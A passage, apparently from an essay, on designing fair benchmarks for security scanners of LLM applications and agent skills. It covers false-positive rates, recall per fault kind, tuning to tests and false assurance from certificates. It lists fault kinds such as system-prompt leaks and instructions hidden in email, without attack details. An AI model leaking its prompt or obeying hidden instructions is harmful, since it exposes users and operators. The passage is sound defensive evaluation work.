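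All the scanners would have the same budget, including spending on language models. In RealVuln, the general-purpose models cost between $8 and $136 per 100,000 lines of code, with no clear link between price and performance. A crashed scan should count as one that found nothing. Pellew and Raza score crashed scans this way, which lowered the result for Claude Opus 4.6 because it finished only 19 of the 26 applications.

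Finally, the benchmark's operator should sell neither scanners nor models. AI-Infra-Guard's results show how much can depend on the test. Its false positive rate was at most 18.67% on its maker's collection of skills. *MalTool* (2026) tested it on harmless tools for AI agents and found rates typically between 30% and more than 50%. The two tests examined different parts of the product, so who ran each test may explain little of the gap, but a buyer who saw only the maker's figure would have been too optimistic.

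### Two imaginary scanners

Scanner A flags nearly everything, while Scanner B is more selective. Both scan the 100 hidden applications and their 100 repaired versions. An engineer needs 15 minutes to check each flag.

| | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty applications flagged (recall) | 98 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Repaired twins flagged (false positive rate) | 95 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Pairs with both verdicts right | 5 | 56 |
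| Precision | 51% | 91% |
| F3 | 90 | 64 |
| Youden's J | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Time to check the flags | 48 hours | 17 hours |

Scanner A flags an application almost as often after the repair as before, so its verdict is weak evidence of whether the fault is there, and the travel company's engineer couldn't use it to check a repair. J and the number of correct pairs both show this weakness, but a benchmark that reported only recall or only F3 would rank A first.

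Real scanners come close to A. *The Devil Wears Markdown* describes a test in which Cisco's skill scanner flagged more than half of the harmless skills, for a J of 0.36. Two general-purpose code scanners in the same test raised more alerts on harmless skills than on malicious ones. One of them, YARA, averaged 106 alerts per harmless skill and 60 per malicious one.

Cisco's scanner had the opposite problem under the stricter rule that Wang and colleagues used. It raised few false alarms but missed most of the malicious skills. Its J on a random sample of their collection was 0.06, hardly better than scanner A's.

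Scanner B's total hides something the travel company needs to know. Suppose its 62 detections break down like this:

| Kind of fault | Detected by scanner B (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Dangerous advice | 19 |
| Leaks of the system prompt | 18 |
| Leaks of customers' data | 14 |
| Instructions hidden in email | 9 |
| False refunds | 2 |

If the operator extended the rule from Brokman and colleagues to the whole scanner and required 80% recall, B would qualify only for dangerous advice and system prompt leaks. These figures are rough because there are only 20 cases of each kind. The 95% interval for false refunds runs from about 1% to 32%, and even 32% is too low for a company whose main worry is false refunds.

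### Tuning, ageing and false assurance

Developers will tune their scanners to any test that affects sales. Older benchmarks for code scanners made this easy. The OWASP Benchmark has about 2,740 artificial Java test cases, and NIST's Juliet collection also consists of short artificial programs. Pellew and Raza argue that a tool can do well on such programs by matching patterns, even if it can't follow data through a real application. They also cite a language model that had an F1 of 68% on a popular collection of faulty code and 3% on one with cleaner labels.

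RealVuln uses complete applications instead, but they are public, and the models it tests have probably seen some of them in training. Pellew and Raza plan to add code published after the models' training ended. For LLM scanners, hidden pairs would give some protection. The operator could compare each tool's results on public and hidden pairs, and a large gap would suggest tuning. Some tuning would benefit users, for example if the developers of scanner B responded to its 2 out of 20 by writing better refund attacks.

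In 2015, the antivirus testers AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin withdrew their awards to the Chinese company Qihoo 360 because the products it submitted used a different detection engine from the one customers got by default. Scanner benchmark operators can avoid this by downloading the public release and testing it with its default settings. Antivirus tests also count false alarms on clean files, so a product that blocks everything fails.

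Faults in LLM systems change at different rates, so another objection, that a benchmark can't keep up with them, applies to some faults more than others. A jailbreak wording may stop working when a supplier updates a model, but a refund function without a permission check stays vulnerable until someone adds one. The benchmark's operator could use open-weight models, whose files don't change, and repeat its own attacks before each round to confirm that the planted faults still work.

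RealVuln gives each version of its test an identifier calculated from the labels, code and prompts, so an old score can be matched to the test that produced it. A scanner's certificate should also name the scanner's version and expire after some months, because scanners change quickly too.

The most serious objection is that a certificate could itself create false assurance. A salesperson could tell the travel company's customers that a certified scanner found nothing, and few of them would ask what the certificate covers. When FAR.AI evaluates models, it treats a failure as informative and a pass only as a minimum. Scanner certifiers could reduce this risk by doing the same and reporting recall for each kind of fault instead of issuing a single seal.

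The engineer could then work out how much a clean scan should lower her suspicion of a fault. Scanner B has 10% recall for false refunds, so a clean scan would lower a 50% suspicion of that fault only to about 47%, even if the scanner never raised a false alarm about refunds. She would still have to test the refunds another way.
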